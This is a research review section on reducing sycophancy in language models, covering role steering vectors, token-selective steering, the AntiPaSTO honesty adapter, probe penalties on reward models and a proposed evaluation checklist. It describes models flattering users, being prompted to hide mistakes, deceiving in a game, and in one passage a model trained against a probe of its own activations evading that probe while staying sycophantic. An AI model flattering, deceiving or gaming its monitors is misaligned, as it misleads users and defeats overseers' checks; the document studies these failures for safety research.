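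Before training, a developer can still roughly forecast whether an unwanted trait will increase or decrease by sampling replies from the current model, scoring them for both the reward and the trait, and checking whether the scores rise together. The comparison should probably be between replies to the same prompt, because many reinforcement learning methods reward a reply relative to other replies to that prompt. A model might be warmer but less accurate on medical questions than on trivia because medical questions are more personal and harder. Warmth and accuracy would then be negatively correlated across prompts, but this would not make training for warmth favour the less accurate of two replies to the same prompt.

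## How to design an intervention that moves only one trait

A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy without changing anything else can intervene while the model runs or during training. Some researchers have tried to make the steering vector more precise by removing its overlap with another behaviour or by using separate vectors for facts and opinions, but the gains have been modest or uncertain. Others have changed where the vector comes from or which tokens it affects, or have stopped using a fixed vector.

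### Ready-made vectors for skeptical roles

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested whether a vector can reduce sycophancy without being built from examples of it. They used the role vectors that Lu and colleagues published with the Assistant Axis. Each is a model's average activation when it plays a role minus its average activation as the default assistant, scaled to length 1. They added the vectors for a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge to one middle layer of Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. For comparison, they built a targeted vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

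The test had 300 philosophy questions. In each, the user states a position and the model picks one of two answers. The main measure was

sycophancy logit = log P(answer that matches the user) − log P(other answer)

Before steering, the logit was 1.01 in Gemma and 3.00 in Qwen, and the models sided with the user 59.7% and 84% of the time. Steering changed these figures as follows:

| Vector | Gemma, logit | Gemma, rate (points) | Qwen, logit | Qwen, rate (points) |
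|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three role vectors had 68% of the targeted vector's effect on the logit in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. For the effect on rates, the order reverses, with about 103% in Gemma and 62% in Qwen. This is mainly because the judge vector more than halved Qwen's preference for the user's answer but seldom changed which answer Qwen chose. A vector that only made the model less sure of every answer would have a similar effect.

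The random vectors also weaken the Qwen result. They lowered the logit about 40% as much as the roles did, and they varied so much that the roles lie only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect on the logit, as did steering toward a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator, so the choice of role clearly matters in that model.

A role's name does not reliably predict which direction to steer. Steering toward the scientist and contrarian roles reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen it was steering away from them that reduced it. Adding the Assistant Axis lowered Qwen's logit by 2.41, more than the targeted vector did. If the axis kept its original sign, this reduced sycophancy by pushing Qwen toward its default helpful persona, as capping did in Lu and colleagues' case study.

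To check that the steered model didn't simply disagree with everyone, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With either the skeptic or the judge vector, it gave the right fact in all 16 cases. But so did the unsteered model, which means there was no factual sycophancy to remove. Eight correct replies to eight true claims are also compatible with an error rate as high as 31%.

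An earlier keyword count gave the judge vector 14 out of 16 and the targeted vector only 9, because it missed correct answers in unexpected wording. When an OpenAI model graded the replies instead, both vectors scored 16.

### Steering only some tokens

Role vectors push every token by the same amount, including tokens that need no correction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* proposes two methods that leave such tokens alone. Both start with a classifier that separates honest from dishonest replies. It provides a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m. A token's score is ρ = h · v, and the methods act only if ρ is below m:

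mirror steering: new h = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

target steering: new h = h + (s − ρ)v

Here s is a score typical of honest replies, or somewhat higher. Suppose m = 2, s = 6 and α = 1. A token that scores −1 moves to 5 under mirror steering and to 6 under target steering. A token that scores 1.9 moves only to 2.1 under mirror steering, but still moves to 6 under target steering.

This difference probably explains the side effects. In Llama-3.3-70B, much ordinary text scores near or below the honesty boundary, and target steering toward honesty made the model worse at general tasks. Mirror steering preserved general ability best. Uniform steering lowered scores on all three ability tests, even at the strength the team chose as best.

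The researchers created the bad behaviour with system prompts that told the model either to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive toward distressed users. In Llama, all three methods recovered much of the lost honesty and compassion. In longer conversations, uniform steering led to the most repetition and mirror steering to the least.

The honesty direction also worked on other tasks. On the MASK benchmark, target steering raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and mirror steering raised it to 75.5%. The same direction also worked on a version fine-tuned on risky financial data, although the researchers had extracted it before that fine-tuning. Target steering raised that version's score from 46.2% to 79.4%, and mirror steering raised it to 74.6%.

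These gains can make a model less helpful in ways that ability tests don't measure. In a version of the game Among Us, hidden impostors have to deceive the rest of the crew. When the researchers steered only the impostors toward honesty, the crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. The impostors became more honest, but also much worse opponents for a user who wants to play against a model that can bluff. Honesty and compliance also conflict in MASK, because its prompts push the model to state a falsehood and a more honest model complies less.

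For its main results, the team scores honesty under honesty steering and compassion under compassion steering. Scoring both traits under each kind of steering would show whether making the model more honest also makes it less compassionate. The team leaves sycophancy and refusal to future work.

### A control that works in both directions

In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) trained a control meant to turn honesty up or down. Training uses 800 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, "honest" or "dishonest", and stop before the model replies. About 95% of the activation at the last token is the same in both prompts, and the difference is the training signal.

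Instead of adding this difference as a vector, Clark trains an adapter that changes how some of the model's weight matrices process their input. A singular value decomposition splits each matrix into input directions V, strengths S and output directions U. The adapter rotates the input directions and rescales the strengths:

W(α) = U(S + αΔS)R(α)Vᵀ + remainder

The adapter leaves the matrix unchanged at α = 0. Training pushes the activation in opposite directions at α = +1 and α = −1. It also limits how much next-token probabilities can change, and penalises the adapter if these two settings don't shift the model's preferences in opposite directions.

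The evaluation used 1,360 moral dilemmas from everyday life. Clark added 40 control questions that honesty should not affect, such as whether to choose blue or red as a favourite colour. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped. The results for the two larger models are the best from a limited search over settings:

| Model and method | Honesty, intended direction | Honesty, wrong direction | Control questions |
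|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M, AntiPaSTO | 42.9 | 4.6 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO | 29.9 | 1.9 | 47.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B, prompting | 10.0 | 1.3 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, AntiPaSTO | 51.2 | 8.4 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AntiPaSTO | 12.9 | 3.0 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompting | 31.5 | 20.7 | 34.2 |

The paper reports that AntiPaSTO beats prompting by a factor of 6.9 on Gemma-3-1B, using a score that combines these flips and weights them by the model's confidence. The raw percentages give a less flattering comparison. One can measure precision as

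(intended − wrong) / (intended − wrong + control)

This measure is 37% for AntiPaSTO and 39% for prompting the model to be honest or dishonest. AntiPaSTO changes many more answers about honesty, but by this measure it is no more selective than prompting.

A small push might flip a model's choice between blue and red only because the model has a weak preference between them. Measuring log-odds avoids this problem, and it also shows effects beyond honesty. In OLMo-3-7B-Think, moving α from 0 to +1 shifted the log-odds by an average of 0.6 for honesty answers, 0.6 for maths answers and 1.2 for arbitrary preferences.

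The dilemmas also measure how the model weighs honesty against self-interest or loyalty, which is different from honesty in the strict sense. In one example, the model has to say whether an employee who is late after a party should tell the boss a white lie. If the model represents the white lie as the better choice, it is being honest when it recommends it.

### Changing the reward or the weights

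Training methods change the model permanently, so nobody has to steer it later. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, worked on the reward model, the program that scores replies during post-training. They trained a probe on its activations to give each reply a sycophancy score S, which they subtracted from the original reward R:

new reward = R − λS

Suppose a flattering reply has R = 2.0 and S = 1.5, while a frank one has R = 1.6 and S = −1.0. The flattering reply has the higher original reward, R. With λ = 0.3, the new reward, R − λS, is 1.55 for the flattering reply and 1.90 for the frank one, so the frank reply now ranks higher.

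Papadatos and Freedman trained their probe on factual examples as well as opinions. In the factual examples, they labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user and the assistant were both wrong. If the data had contained only opinions, with every agreement labelled sycophantic, the probe would have learned to penalise any agreement, even with a user who says the Earth is round.

In the researchers' main test, a language model wrote up to 32 comments on a poem that the user said they liked or disliked, and the reward model chose the best. As the number of comments increased, the selected feedback depended more on the user's opinion with the original reward, but less with the new one. The test only selected among replies and did not train the model that wrote them, and the researchers left any trade-off with performance to future work.

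*Features as Rewards* (2026) later used probes as rewards in actual reinforcement learning, though to reduce hallucination rather than sycophancy. The probes rewarded the model for retracting or correcting false claims, and hallucinations fell by 58% when the system also chose the best of 32 samples. In both projects, the probe reads a different model from the one that writes the replies. This is a sensible precaution because a model trained against a probe of its own activations could change those activations to lower its sycophancy score while its replies stayed just as sycophantic. Even when the probe reads a separate model, the model in training could learn wording that the probe scores incorrectly, so researchers need to test the behaviour separately.

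Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, instead trained an honesty direction v into the weights of Llama 2 13B Chat. The main part of the loss was

0.5 × (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2

which falls as the activation h lines up with v. A smaller term rewarded correct answers, to keep the output coherent. On 21 prompts that gave the model a reason to lie, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the tuned model more honest in 71% of cases and the original in 19%. Ordinary training on correct answers had no significant effect on such prompts. Tuning also did somewhat better than steering, but the difference could be chance.

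The tuned model predicted Wikipedia text as well as the original, so its general language ability seemed intact. However, Ackerman noticed a "compulsive earnestness" in situations that call for a white lie, and greater sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. Both could easily make an assistant less helpful, and a test on Wikipedia text would not detect either.

Another way to limit side effects is to train fewer parts of the model. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) tuned only a small set of attention heads linked to sycophancy. This reduced sycophancy about as much as training the whole model, without the same loss in reasoning, maths and coding. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) applies the idea to individual neurons that a probe selects. Fine-tuning that preserves refusal also aims to limit side effects, but it protects chosen features instead of restricting training to chosen parts.

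Training only a few components can still change more than one trait. In Llama 2 13B, the heads linked to sycophancy attended strongly to the user's objection but also gathered information from the rest of the input. Training them could therefore also change how the model responds to a useful correction, and tests of maths and coding would not detect this.

### A minimum test for selectivity

A sycophancy score can fall for several reasons that have nothing to do with a selective change. A minimum test needs one measurement for each:

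| What else could explain the result | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The model disagrees with everyone | Replies to both false and true claims from users |
| The model has stopped changing its mind | Responses to pressure and to real evidence |
| The effect is limited to one kind of question | Facts and opinions, scored separately |
| The model has become more or less compliant | Refusal of harmful and of harmless requests |
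| The model has become worse in general | Knowledge, reasoning and coherence |
| The strength happened to suit the method | The full set of results at several strengths |
| Any disturbance would do the same | Random directions at the same strength |

Dual-stance evaluation, as Buchan used it, covers the first row. For the second row, the user should object to right answers as well as wrong ones, and in some conversations supply a relevant passage. The model can then keep its answer, switch to another, or drop its answer without giving another. Aamir and Bin Adil found that Llama-3.2-1B dropped its answer in 8.2% of conversations and Qwen2.5-1.5B in 1.4%. These cases should be counted separately, because a model that retracts every answer would pass a test that counts only wrong final answers.

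Even within one kind of question, steering can reduce one form of sycophancy while increasing another. *Beacon* (2025) steered Qwen 2.5 7B on 45 test items and raised its accuracy from 67% to 76%. The published percentages imply that failures due to emotional framing fell from seven to two, but hedged sycophancy rose from four to seven. These numbers are small, but they are a good reason to report each type of failure separately.

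An intervention's effect on refusal needs to be measured directly, because the direction of its steering vector is a poor guide to it. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a steering vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. They also found that a single pattern, running from terse to elaborate replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects across behaviours. Reply length is therefore worth recording too, especially since a judge may mistake a longer reply for a more careful one.

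A fair comparison also requires that the methods reduce sycophancy by the same amount. If one method cuts it by 5 points and another by 30, the weaker one will usually have smaller side effects. Researchers should use a separate set of questions to find the strength at which each method gives the same reduction, then compare side effects at those strengths.

The vector under test should be compared with several random control directions of the same length. This can still be too weak a test. In a small check by Ong and colleagues, a random direction changed scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the median significant side effect of a learned vector was 0.20 to 0.25. A learned vector for an unrelated trait, such as conciseness, would be a stricter and more informative control.

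The test also needs enough questions to support a claim that nothing changed. If a model makes no errors on n questions, the highest error rate p still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model answers eight questions without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate of 5% at the same confidence takes 59 questions without a mistake, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

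None of this takes an unusually large amount of compute. A test could use eight sets of 200 questions, covering true claims, false claims, pressure, evidence, opinions, harmful requests, harmless requests and general ability. Running each question once without steering, once at each of five steering strengths, and once with each of ten random directions at a single strength would produce 25,600 replies. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 for each model in their study.

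### Role vectors and AntiPaSTO under the test

The table compares the published experiments on role vectors and AntiPaSTO with this standard:

| Measurement | Role vectors | AntiPaSTO |
|---|---|---|
| False factual claims from users | 8 claims, in Qwen only | Never measured |
| True factual claims from users | 8 claims, in Qwen only | Never measured |
| Pressure after an answer | Never measured | Never measured |
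| Real evidence | Never measured | Never measured |
| Opinions | 300 philosophy questions | Moral dilemmas, but no user opinion to agree with |
| Refusal of harmful and harmless requests | Never measured | Never measured |
| General ability | Never measured | A few maths questions among the 40 controls |
| Several strengths | Eight on opinions, one on facts | One in each direction |
| Random directions | Ten on opinions, no matched control on facts | None |

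In the role-vector study, Kelkar and colleagues tested one random direction on the factual claims, but they mistakenly applied it at ten times the strength used for the roles, and the model produced only repetitive text. They acknowledge this and list the lack of general ability tests among their limitations.

For role vectors, the most important missing measurement is how the model responds to evidence. A human skeptic asks for evidence and accepts it when it is good, but a skeptic vector might make a model resist the user's evidence as well as the user's opinion. The philosophy questions can't detect this because the user never offers any evidence. Lee's steering against yielding had this flaw, since it also removed most of Qwen3-4B's corrections.

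AntiPaSTO is meant to control honesty but lacks a basic test of whether the model's statements match what it represents as true. The MASK benchmark could test this with little extra work. Running it alongside the control questions at α = −1, 0 and +1 would show whether the intervention changes honesty more than it changes answers to the control questions, such as the model's favourite colour.
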